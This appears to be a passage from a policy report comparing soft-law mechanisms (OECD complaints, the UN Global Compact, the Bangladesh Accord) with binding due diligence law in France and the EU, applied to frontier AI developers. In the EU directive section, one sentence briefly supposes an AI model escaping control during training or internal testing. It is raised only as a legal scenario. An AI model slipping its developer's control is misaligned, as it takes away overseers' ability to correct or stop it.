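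A finding against an uncooperative company can still have an effect later. In January 2022, after mediation had failed, the UK office found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without proper due diligence on alleged abuses in Cambodia. The parties resumed talks in January 2025 and have since reached an agreement, about six years after the original complaint. Agreements can also break down. The Norwegian telecoms company Telenor sold its Myanmar subsidiary after the 2021 coup, and 474 Myanmar organisations complained about the sale. The two sides signed a memorandum but later disagreed over a scheme to protect people at risk because of their digital records. In December 2025 the Norwegian office found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and that the company should take an active role in remedy.

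### What the totals show

The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Individuals filed 71% of them. The outcome figures cover only the 56 complaints the offices closed that year, most of which had been filed earlier. The percentages in the table are the OECD's, except for the two agreement rates in the fourth and fifth rows. Some counts are calculated from the percentages.

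| Outcome in 2025 | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office accepted the complaint | 30 | 56 closed complaints | 54% |
| Parties went to mediation | 12 | 30 accepted complaints | 40% |
| Mediation led to agreement | 3 | 12 mediated complaints | 25% |
| Parties agreed, with or without mediation | 7 | 30 accepted complaints | 23% |
| Parties agreed, with or without mediation | 7 | 56 closed complaints | 13% |
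| Office found a breach of the Guidelines | 7 | 23 accepted complaints without agreement | 30% |

The success rate depends on the denominator. An office could truthfully say that a quarter of mediations succeeded, while a complainant deciding whether to file would care more that one in eight closed complaints ended in agreement. The mediation rate also varies by year. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* reports rates of 73% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, based on only 11 and 7 cases. The fall is a bad sign, but the samples are too small to establish a trend.

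None of these figures shows how often complainants obtained a remedy, and the OECD does not give that rate. An agreement may provide compensation or only further talks, and many agreements are confidential. Some companies also change their conduct without signing an agreement.

OECD Watch asks more directly whether complainants got remedy, but it counts only complaints from communities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which leaves out unions and most individuals. For 2024, the OECD counted seven agreements among 52 closed complaints from all sources, whereas OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* lists three agreements that the offices facilitated and one that the parties reached on their own. OECD Watch found remedy in only two NGO cases in 2018, according to its *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). An earlier review of 250 complaints over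 the system's first 15 years concluded that they had almost never led to companies being held accountable, according to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*.

The offices accepted 86% of the 14 NGO complaints they closed in 2025, compared with 63% of the 8 from unions and 39% of the 28 from individuals. The OECD attributes the low overall acceptance rate partly to complaints from individuals, who may struggle to build a case or misunderstand what the offices do. It attributes the long delays to a few very complex cases and a shortage of staff. The average office has 1.79 full-time staff, and more than a third have one or fewer.

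OECD Watch agrees about the staffing but considers it secondary. Its *State of Remedy 2025* (July 2026) credits many complaints with contributing to remedy or to better business practices, but puts the standards' voluntary nature first among the things that need to change and calls for binding regulation. Its paper on 2024 argued that most offices give neither companies nor complainants a real incentive to take part.

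The OECD's data mostly support OECD Watch on this point. The most common reason for failing to agree in 2025 was that the company declined mediation, which happened in 39% of the cases without agreement. More staff would make the process faster but could not make a company attend. Refusals accounted for a larger share of failures in 2023, at 64%, so companies have become more willing to attend, but fewer of those that attend now settle. Voluntary participation therefore explains only some of the failures to agree, and a company that does attend still loses very little by leaving without an agreement.

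### How a complaint against an AI developer would run

No complaint about a frontier AI model is publicly known to have reached a National Contact Point, but one may exist because the offices do not always name the parties. The OECD counted 13 complaints in 2025 about information and communication companies, a group that includes AI and social media firms. This was nearly double the sector's usual share of all complaints.

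In the closest known case, an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office in April 2021 about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its app. The parties could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the office found that Uber had breached the Guidelines in three respects, one of which was how it deactivated drivers' accounts. Given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias, the process was not transparent enough and lacked an effective way to complain. The office was able to handle a complaint about an automated system, but took four years to do so.

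The current Guidelines would give a complaint about a frontier model a firm basis. Governments rewrote the chapter on science, technology and innovation in 2023. Under the new chapter, as Accountability Console summarises it, companies should carry out due diligence on the harm their technology may do, from development through to use, including harm from known or foreseeable misuse. Complainants could also judge a company's conduct against the OECD's guidance on responsible AI. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the OECD published this guidance on 19 February 2026 to help companies apply the Guidelines.

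Suppose a German public health charity learns that an American developer is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The charity believes the developer has skipped tests that its own frontier safety framework requires. Because complaints can concern planned activities, the charity can file one before the model is released.

The charity could file in Germany, where people would use the model. The German office would then have to consult its American counterpart, and the complaint would probably end up in Washington. The developer trains its models and decides on releases in the United States, so both the formal rule and the habit of letting the office in the company's home country lead favor handling the complaint there. The Irish office also sent the Facebook complaint to Washington.

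The American office belongs to the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs and was still working, according to the latest public evidence. In 2025 it discussed the Agent Orange complaint with the Australian National Contact Point, which wrote in May 2026 that the American office had "engaged diligently". It also ran a few events in 2025 and joined the team reviewing Norway's office. But it has only two to three full-time staff and received 16% of all complaints filed worldwide from 2023 to 2025, the largest share of any country. The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs* (2025) records staff concerns that resources had not kept up with a growing workload, including "business conduct mediations". In a national action plan quoted in Global NAPs' *USA*, the Biden administration promised a new advisory body and changes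 to the office's confidentiality policy, but the next administration has other priorities.

The charity's first difficulty would be evidence. At the initial assessment it would have to substantiate its claims, though not prove them, and the company would hold the test results. Gamma benefited from this problem. A published safety framework would help, because the charity could compare the company's promises with its disclosures at release. Without a leak or a whistleblower, though, the charity might have little more than suspicion.

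Even a prompt assessment would take about three months, and the office has no power to delay the model's release in the meantime. If the office accepted the complaint, the developer could decline mediation, especially if anyone was suing it over similar risks. If the developer agreed to mediation, the charity would have to keep anything it learned about the tests confidential, which could be a serious problem if it wanted to warn the public.

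If talks failed, the American office would publish a final statement, probably with recommendations. Its long-standing practice is not to rule on whether companies have breached the Guidelines, so the charity would be unlikely to get even the kind of finding that Privacy International won against Gamma. A complaint filed in December 2026 that took the 2025 average of 883 days would end in May 2029, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

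Google might face a tougher procedure than its American rivals. Its DeepMind laboratory is in London, so complainants could argue that the relevant decisions were made there and that the UK office should lead. That office has more than three staff and has found breaches by Gamma and Bonsucro. China does not adhere to the Guidelines, so anyone complaining about a Chinese developer would have to file in an adhering country where the developer does business, as two French members of parliament did with the fast-fashion company Shein. The French office found in September 2025 that Shein had breached several provisions, although Shein disputed the office's analysis.

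The system is much better suited to harms that unfold slowly and have identifiable victims. For example, workers who label training data for an AI developer's contractor could name the people affected, document their pay and ask for a specific sum, much as the Bralima workers did. The harm could also still be remedied even if mediation started late.

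## The UN Global Compact and the Bangladesh factory accord compared

Testing whether norms change companies in general requires data on many companies and a comparison group, which individual disputes such as those over Virunga and FinFisher cannot provide. The best studies concern two schemes with nearly opposite designs. The UN Global Compact admits almost any company and does not check what its members report. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a contract between clothing brands and trade unions, engineers inspected factories, their findings were published, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration.

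### What the Compact asks of its members

Two of the Compact's ten principles are that members should respect human rights and avoid complicity in others' abuses. Under the four labour principles, members should accept unions and collective bargaining and help end forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Under the three environmental principles, they should take a precautionary approach to environmental problems and promote greater responsibility and cleaner technology. The tenth principle, added in 2004, is that they should work against corruption. No principle covers product safety, so an AI developer could follow all ten without testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

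A company joins the UN Global Compact by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. Berliner and Prakash (2014) explain in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* that neither the Compact nor any outside auditor verifies the yearly reports that members file. The lack of verification was deliberate. Ruggie, who had helped create the Compact, called its core "a learning forum" and hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones. In 2010, an interviewer asked Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, whether it had ever expelled a company for misconduct. Kell replied that the Compact "does not make judgments" and kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn.

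The Compact expels members that fail to report. According to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*, each of the 657 had missed reports for at least two years. In the second half of that year, the Compact expelled 372 companies and gained 729. The rule is now stricter. The Compact counts more than 20,000 member companies in over 160 countries. After the July 2026 deadline, its list of *Non-Communicating Participants* had 4,941 names, equal to about a quarter of that membership, though many will probably file late and remain members.

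Few frontier AI developers appear to have joined. Meta became a member in September 2021, and its *Company Information* page on the UN Global Compact's website shows reports in September 2022 and December 2023. The Compact then labeled Meta non-communicating for missing a deadline in August 2024, and a later copy of the page shows the same label for a deadline in July 2025. Meta may have caught up since, because its latest human rights report, from August 2026, still lists the Compact among the channels it uses for annual reporting. Microsoft, which trains its own models and rents computing power to other developers, has belonged since November 2006, and its membership page lists it as active. The chipmaker Nvidia joined in June 2022, according to its own entry. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has joined.

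Meta joined the Compact four years after the massacres in Myanmar, and the entry rules did not require anyone to examine the company's part in the massacres. Meta later got into trouble with the Compact over paperwork.

### What happened to American companies that joined

Critics call the result "bluewashing", after the blue of the UN flag, because companies enjoy the UN's good name while avoiding the expensive work. Berliner and Prakash tested this on 2,950 American companies, 42 of them Compact members, between 2000 and 2010. They took ratings that a research firm sells to investors and split them into two scores.

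The first score counts "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy. A company can earn these cheaply, even with a programme that achieves little. The second counts "concerns", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions or a major labour controversy among suppliers. Removing a concern usually means changing how the business runs. Earlier research on the environmental ratings supports separating the two, since concerns tracked companies' actual pollution and strengths did not.

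Berliner and Prakash then compared how each member's scores changed after it joined with how non-members' scores changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between companies and trends that affect all of them. Relative to non-members, the companies that joined gained 1.45 standard deviations in strengths, which were cheap to add, but their concerns, which were expensive to avoid, also rose by 0.71. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary across companies. Most companies here scored zero on both counts, so one extra concern is a large change on this scale.

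The finding that members got worse deserves some caution because it rests on only 42 members, and these companies already had more concerns than others before they joined. Some may have joined because they saw criticism coming, in which case their concerns would have risen anyway. Membership may also attract scrutiny that turns up more problems. Berliner and Prakash tried several ways to account for differences between members and non-members, such as matching members with similar non-members and using the number of Compact members in the same industry to predict who would join. Most of their estimates agree, but in one stricter model the gain in strengths disappears and the rise in concerns is borderline. The study gives good reason to doubt that joining improved costly conduct, but weaker reason to think that joining made it worse.

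Other researchers have found better results for the Compact. Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010), whose work Berliner and Prakash review, examined the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that members were more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. A smaller study of car makers and utilities found that members were more likely to publish sustainability reports in a standard format. These results conflict with the American ones less than they seem to, because policies and reports are the kind of inexpensive improvement that Berliner and Prakash also observed. Neither study accounted for the possibility that better companies had chosen to join.

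Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is a cleaner test of whether monitoring matters, because its rules changed partway through. Early studies found that members did little for the environment beyond what they would have done anyway. In 2005 the programme brought in outside monitors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), also cited by Berliner and Prakash, found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The industry and the programme's aims had stayed much the same, so the monitoring is the most likely cause.

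### A contract with inspectors

Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had reached an agreement, the Accord, that more than 200 brands eventually signed. No government required brands to join, so joining the Accord was as voluntary as joining the Compact. But brands that signed took on contractual duties, and in that respect the Accord was more binding than soft law.

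The Bangladesh accord relied on the brands' buying power. Each brand had to make its Bangladeshi suppliers accept inspection by engineers under a Safety Inspector. The inspector could not work for a brand, union or factory, and had two weeks to give each report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives, and at most six weeks to publish it. The brands then had to require repairs on a fixed timetable. If a factory refused, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

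The Accord also addressed cost, which most codes of conduct do not. Brands funded the programme in proportion to their purchases, up to $500,000 a year each. They had to agree prices, loans or other terms that made the repairs affordable, and to maintain their orders for the first two years where this was commercially viable. Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and could complain to the inspector in confidence.

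A committee of three brand and three union representatives, with a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), oversaw the programme and decided disputes within 21 days. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

By May 2017 the programme had inspected 1,524 factories and counted another 71 as terminated, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017*. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) reports that inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations by October 2018. Factories had fixed, or said they had fixed, 90% of the hazards from the first round of inspections, but only about 470 factories had finished every repair. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) credits the Accord with safer conditions for more than 2.5 million workers but also describes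 substantial delays.

The Accord had to leave Bangladesh in May 2020 after a long legal battle, according to The Daily Star. A local body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over its staff and inspections. The brands' contract with the unions continued under new agreements and covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers at the end of September 2026, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

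The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives the latest detailed figures. By 30 June 2026 inspectors had found 156,325 hazards and confirmed the repair of 81% of them. The 2018 figure of 90% also included repairs that factories had reported but nobody had yet checked. Counted that way, the 2026 figure is 88%. New factories also keep joining with unrepaired buildings, which lowers the average. Some dangers get much faster treatment than others. Inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers, all of which were either repaired (51%) or out of use (49%).

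These figures are all counts of hazards, and nobody can say how many lives the repairs have saved. Large building collapses are rare, so several years without one would, on its own, be only weak evidence that the repairs had prevented any.

### Arbitration against two brands

In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause against two global fashion brands. In separate cases, they accused each brand of failing to make factories repair hazards on time and failing to ensure that the factories could pay for the work. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear both claims. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, two months before the hearing. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had done what they promised in the settlements. It never ruled on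 whether they had broken the Accord, and the brands' names remain secret.

The second brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for workers' campaigns, according to IndustriALL. In *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), the federation put the total from both settlements at more than $2.3 million. Each case took less than a year and a half from filing to settlement, much less than the average complaint to a National Contact Point. Unlike companies in that system, the brands faced a tribunal that could rule against them, and both agreed to pay before it ruled.

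### The Alliance as a rival explanation

A scheme with a weaker contract also got results, which makes it harder to conclude that the binding contract caused the Accord's repairs. A group of mostly American buyers, including Walmart, Target and Costco, stayed out of the Accord and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had similar aims but committed its members to less, particularly on paying for repairs. The Alliance reported that factories had fixed 75.2% of their safety problems by April 2017, according to NYU Stern (2017). The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reports that the Alliance handed its factories over to a national programme in 2018, when repairs were about 90% complete.

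The two groups of factories may have differed from the start, and the Alliance had good reason to keep pace with the Accord because the press compared them. Still, the similar repair rates suggest that many of the repairs happened because both schemes had inspectors in the buildings and customers who could take their orders elsewhere. The Accord's contract probably mattered more for money and for how long the scheme lasted. The Alliance ended after five years, whereas the Accord's brands are still under contract in 2026.

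The Alliance also made possible the only randomised experiment in this field. Bangladesh had passed a law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. The Alliance's 29 buyers planned to enforce the law on their suppliers in stages, and Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, had the order randomised. Of 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, half got some training and six months of close monitoring in 2017 and 2018, while the other half waited. The factories did not know they were part of an experiment.

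Enforcement raised compliance with the law by 0.22 standard deviations. Committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. Safety improved by 0.16 standard deviations on an index based mainly on an independent checklist. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor, which Boudreau attributes to better reporting. Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably fall.

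These effects are real but small, and they came mostly from factories with better managers. In badly managed factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months later, the gain in compliance had lasted, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The experiment tested committees, which are much cheaper than fire doors and concrete columns, and it was too small to measure deaths. The Alliance helped fund the experiment but had no right to review or block the paper.

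Boudreau cites a study that isolates the effect of a commercial threat. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) compared suppliers of the clothing company Gap that narrowly passed a labour audit with suppliers that narrowly failed. Failing led suppliers to improve only when it also put their orders at risk.

### Did safer factories pay lower wages?

Factories that pay for repairs might recover the money from their workers. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, looked for this in six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey. They compared garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, both in the districts that had most of the export factories and in other districts. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and wages rose by about 10%.

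An earlier version of the 2023 paper, a 2020 working paper by Bossavie and colleagues, found much less favorable results. It used the same survey rounds but compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries. The improvement in conditions was smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages first rose by 20% relative to the comparison group, but by 2016 they were 25% below it. The 2023 paper deserves more weight because it is the published version. Both versions found better conditions, but the wage result clearly depends on the choice of comparison group.

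Neither version separates the Accord's effects from those of other changes after Rana Plaza. The government raised the garment industry's minimum wage in December 2013, and brands became warier of small subcontractors. The inspections also mostly excluded unregistered subcontractors, which made up 54% of the country's garment factories in 2015, according to an estimate cited in the 2020 paper.

### What surveys and scores add

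No study of comparable quality exists for the UN Guiding Principles. They apply to every company, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Instead, they have asked companies what they do or scored what companies publish.

The European Commission's *Study on Due Diligence Requirements through the Supply Chain* (2020) surveyed 334 businesses, nine years after the UN endorsed the Principles. Just over a third said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts, and another third did so only in certain areas. Most of the companies that did any due diligence looked no further than their direct suppliers. The true share was likely lower, because companies chose whether to answer and those with something to show were probably more willing to.

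The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has scored large companies against the Principles since 2017, mostly using information they publish. In both 2019 and 2020, nearly half scored zero on every due diligence indicator. The benchmark's average scores are a poor measure of trends because they can change with the companies scored or the scoring method. It began with 98 companies in farming, clothing, and mining and energy. It roughly doubled in size in 2019, when it added electronics makers, and later revised its method and began scoring different industries in different years.

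Even a steady rise in scores would be ambiguous, because a company can raise its score by publishing a policy it already had or by hiring someone to write reports. Facebook would have scored better after adopting its human rights policy in 2021, whatever its ranking software was doing. Conversely, a company that looks harder for abuses finds more of them, as Boudreau's injury registers show, so an honest report can make it look worse than a rival that never checked.

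### Which of these features frontier AI has

The Compact and the Accord differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. Among the narrower studies, the evidence from Responsible Care favors outside monitoring, and the Gap study favors a commercial penalty. Boudreau's experiment suggests that both work better on companies competent enough to respond.

| Feature | Global Compact | Bangladesh Accord | Frontier AI |
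|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None | Engineers under an independent inspector | Some outside testing, mostly on terms the developer accepts |
| Publication | Members' own reports | Inspectors' report on each factory | Developers' own frameworks and test results |
| Penalty | Loss of membership | Loss of orders | No agreed commercial penalty |
| Paying for safety | Each member decides | Brands fund inspections and help make repairs affordable | Each developer decides |
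| Outside enforcement | None | Unions, through arbitration | No comparable contract |

Frontier AI developers are rich and employ very capable engineers, so they resemble Boudreau's well-managed factories more than the ones that failed to improve. However, the repairs they need are less well understood. An inspector in Dhaka could consult a building code and order a fire door, but there is no such code for making a model reliably safe, so inspectors of AI developers would often have to work out the standard while applying it.

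The commercial penalty is also harder to copy. A garment factory may depend on a few brands, while a leading AI developer has millions of customers, most of whom know nothing about its safety tests. Its suppliers of chips and computing power have real leverage over it because they are few and hard to replace. Nvidia and Microsoft could in principle make safety inspections a condition of supply, as the brands made them a condition of orders. But these suppliers profit when developers train larger models, so they would need a strong reason to impose such a condition. The brands had a strong reason after Rana Plaza because their labels were found in the rubble.

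An AI accord would also need an organisation that, like the unions, has standing to enforce the contract and members who would suffer if the contract failed. Unions could fill this role for people who label training data. But the potential victims of a catastrophic risk are the general public, and no organisation represents them the way IndustriALL represents garment workers.

The Accord's slow pace is a more basic problem. It allowed two years for first inspections, and 13 years after Rana Plaza about a fifth of the known hazards still lacked a confirmed repair. Such delay is barely tolerable when each repair makes one building safer, but a developer has to fix a dangerous model before releasing it. The closest parallel in the Bangladesh programme is its treatment of critical boilers, which stayed shut down until they were repaired.

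The effect of any such scheme would also be hard to measure. There are too few frontier developers for a study like Berliner and Prakash's, and all of them would probably know what the others had agreed to. Far more companies use AI models or supply data to developers. A scheme that reached those companies in stages, in random order, could produce the kind of evidence that the Alliance did.

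## How voluntary due diligence became law in Europe

In March 2017 France became the first country to require large companies to carry out general due diligence on human rights and the environment. The European Union followed in 2024 with a directive, a law that each member state must write into its own legislation. Both laws took their central idea from the UN Guiding Principles, which since 2011 had set a similar but voluntary standard for companies. The EU then heavily cut back its directive before any company had to comply.

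### The French duty of vigilance

The French law applies to companies that, with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, according to DG Trésor's *New law on the duty of vigilance of parent companies* (2017). Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" to map the risks, assess subsidiaries and suppliers, reduce the dangers found, set up an alert system and monitor the results. If the plan is poor, a union or campaign group can send the company a formal notice and, three months later, ask a judge to order a better plan.

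Parliament passed the law after the Rana Plaza collapse, despite strong resistance. The employers' federation Medef called it ineffective and a threat to the economy, and 120 right-wing legislators referred it to the Constitutional Council, as *The French Law on Duty of Care* (2018) recounts. The Council upheld most of the text but struck out the fines. A company that breaches its duty can still owe damages, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New French vigilance law complements existing laws for subcontractors* explains, but victims must prove that the breach caused their loss.

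So far, French judges have been more willing to correct a company's plan than to dictate its actions. After a union sued the postal company La Poste over its treatment of subcontracted workers, a Paris tribunal ordered La Poste to improve its risk map, its checks on subcontractors and its alert system. The tribunal refused to order specific measures against illegal work, according to Global Rights Compliance's *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law*. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the finding against the plan on 17 June 2025. National Law Review's *French Judges Rule on Corporate Duty of Vigilance Obligations* (2025) describes this as the first substantive decision under the law, which was then eight years old.

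### The EU directive before and after the cuts

The EU directive is recognisably a legal version of the UN Guiding Principles. Companies must identify harm, prevent or end it, provide remedy, consult the people affected, run a complaints procedure and report publicly. The directive also defines severity the same way. However, the UN guide ranks harms mainly by severity, while the current consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) ranks them by severity and likelihood together. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer could more easily put off work on a grave but improbable danger.

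The directive became narrower at nearly every stage. The table gives the main thresholds for companies based in the EU. The first two rows draw on *EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (2024).

| Stage | EU companies covered | Liability to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's recommendation, March 2021 | All large and all listed companies, plus smaller ones in high-risk sectors | Strict |
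| Commission's proposal, February 2022 | More than 500 employees and €150 million turnover, with lower thresholds in some sectors | EU-wide rule |
| Directive as adopted, June 2024 | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | EU-wide rule for intentional or negligent breaches |
| Directive as amended, February 2026 | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover | Left to national law |

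The last row comes from *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to pass their laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. Under the 2024 version, the largest companies would have had to comply from 2027.

Each state will decide when a company is liable for harm caused by poor due diligence. If the company is liable under national law, the victim must receive full compensation. States no longer have to let unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. They also no longer have to apply their own liability rules when foreign law would normally govern the claim, as it usually does when the harm happens abroad.

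Supervisory authorities can investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The 2024 version had required states to set the maximum at 5% or more. The amendment also abolished the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and reduced routine checks of due diligence's effectiveness from once a year to once every five years.

A less noticed change bars states from setting general due diligence duties that diverge from the directive's on most of the core steps. States may also adjust existing national laws to match the directive's narrower scope, so France could end up covering fewer companies than it has since 2017. States may still set stricter rules for specific products or services, which might leave room for a national due diligence law on AI models. The European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to bring back the lower thresholds.

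### Who wanted the directive cut

The first pressure to weaken the directive came from within Europe. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden" in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the EU-wide liability rule. In May the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for scrapping the directive, although France had pioneered the idea. In June the member states' governments adopted the higher thresholds as their negotiating position.

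The US government objected to the directive's reach over American companies. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU promised that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and mentioned changes to civil liability and the climate obligations. In October the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and his Qatari counterpart warned European leaders that the law could endanger natural gas supplies. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said it could drive the company out of Europe. Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to shield American companies from having to comply.

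The trade statement cannot explain the liability proposal or the higher thresholds, because both came before it. American pressure may have had more influence on the decision to abolish climate plans, which the Commission had at first wanted only to soften. Parliament took its position in November, and JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* dates the provisional deal to 9 December 2025.

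### Which AI developers would be covered

The directive applies to a company based outside the EU, regardless of its number of employees, if the company or its group has a turnover of more than €1.5 billion (roughly $1.75 billion) within the EU for two consecutive financial years. The test uses turnover from the year before the last completed one, so turnover in 2026 and 2027 will probably determine which companies are covered when the duties begin in July 2029.

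| Company | Revenue | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | About $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Amazon | About $41 billion from Germany alone in 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | About $38 billion from Europe in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | About $282 billion worldwide in the year to June 2025 | Almost certainly, since less than 1% of this would be enough |
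| OpenAI | $12.4 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026 | Probably, from 2026 |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion worldwide in 2025; $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | No in 2025, probably yes in 2026 |

The figures for the first four come from their annual reports, and the margins are so wide that more recent numbers would not change the answer.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meets the threshold because it publishes no EU turnover. Its Irish subsidiary has sold directly to EU users since February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*, but the subsidiary's abridged accounts for that year contain no income statement. SearchLab (2026) puts the whole company's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second. If the next two quarters only matched the second, OpenAI would need about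 7% of its sales to be in the EU to cross the threshold.

Anthropic's growth shows how fast a developer can come within the directive's scope. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the revenue figures in the table. About a third of the 2025 total came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026). That is about $1.5 billion, so Anthropic would have missed the threshold even if all of it had come from the EU. At the same ratio, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion abroad in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and less than half of that, if earned in the EU, would meet the threshold for the whole year. However, partners such as Amazon and Google accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, and it is unclear how much of their European business would count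 as Anthropic's own EU turnover.

### Whether the duty extends to harm from an AI model

A covered company must look at its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Upstream, the chain includes everyone who helps make the product or provide the service. A contractor whose workers label training data for Meta would clearly fall within it. Downstream, the chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, not the customers who use it.

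Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects people because of their ethnicity. Under the binding law, the bank's lending is outside the developer's chain of activities because the bank is a customer. The law therefore requires less of the developer than the UN Guiding Principles, the voluntary norm it came from. Under the Principles, the developer would be at least directly linked to the harm and would have to use its leverage over the bank.

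Lawyers for the rejected applicants could still argue that the harm arises from the developer's own operations, because the developer trained the model and runs it on servers it controls. The text offers some support for this argument, since its definition of stakeholders includes people affected by a company's "products, services and operations", and the measures it may require include design changes. But if every use of an online service were part of the provider's own operations, the careful limit on downstream activities would have little effect for software companies.

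No court has ruled on the question, but the duty is probably best read as covering how a developer builds and runs a model, and not most of what customers do with it. It would likely not cover a terrorist's use of a model to design a virus, or anyone's use of a copy of a model whose weights the developer had released. The case for coverage is stronger for a loss of control during training or internal testing, because it would happen inside the company's own operations and the directive protects the right to life. Even then, supervisors used to checking supply chains would have to judge whether the developer's safety tests were adequate.

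### Shell and the Guiding Principles in court

Courts can also make soft law binding without a new statute. Dutch law makes a company liable if it breaches an unwritten standard of care, meaning the conduct society can expect of it. The environmental group Milieudefensie used this rule to sue Shell over climate change. On 26 May 2021, the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut carbon emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

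The court used the UN Guiding Principles to work out what society expects. It considered them authoritative enough to guide the standard of care whether or not Shell had signed up to them. Under the Principles, a company's responsibility exists independently of what governments do, so Shell could not wait for climate legislation. The court also relied on them to extend Shell's responsibility along the value chain, including to the emissions of customers who burn its fuel. Shell had to achieve the required reduction in its own emissions and make its best efforts to reduce those of its customers. The court took the 45% figure from climate science, because the Principles contain no emissions targets.

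In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected the reduction figure but accepted that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, again drawing on human rights and soft law. The court found no scientific consensus on how much a single oil and gas company must cut. Shell already planned to reduce its own emissions by about as much as Milieudefensie wanted. The court doubted that an order covering its customers' emissions would help, since other suppliers could sell them the same fuel.

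The court recognised a duty but did not order Shell to do anything, so each side can accurately describe the outcome in its own favour. Milieudefensie (2026) emphasises that Shell must reduce its emissions, while the lawyers' guide Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) records that the court rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims.

Milieudefensie argues that an obligation without a target is too weak and has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Shell has cross-appealed. The judges will consider whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning adequately, but will hear no new evidence, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) gives expected dates of the end of 2026 for an advisory opinion and the first half of 2027 for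 the ruling, although Chambers says the ruling could come as late as the third quarter of 2027. In April 2026 Milieudefensie also began a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas.

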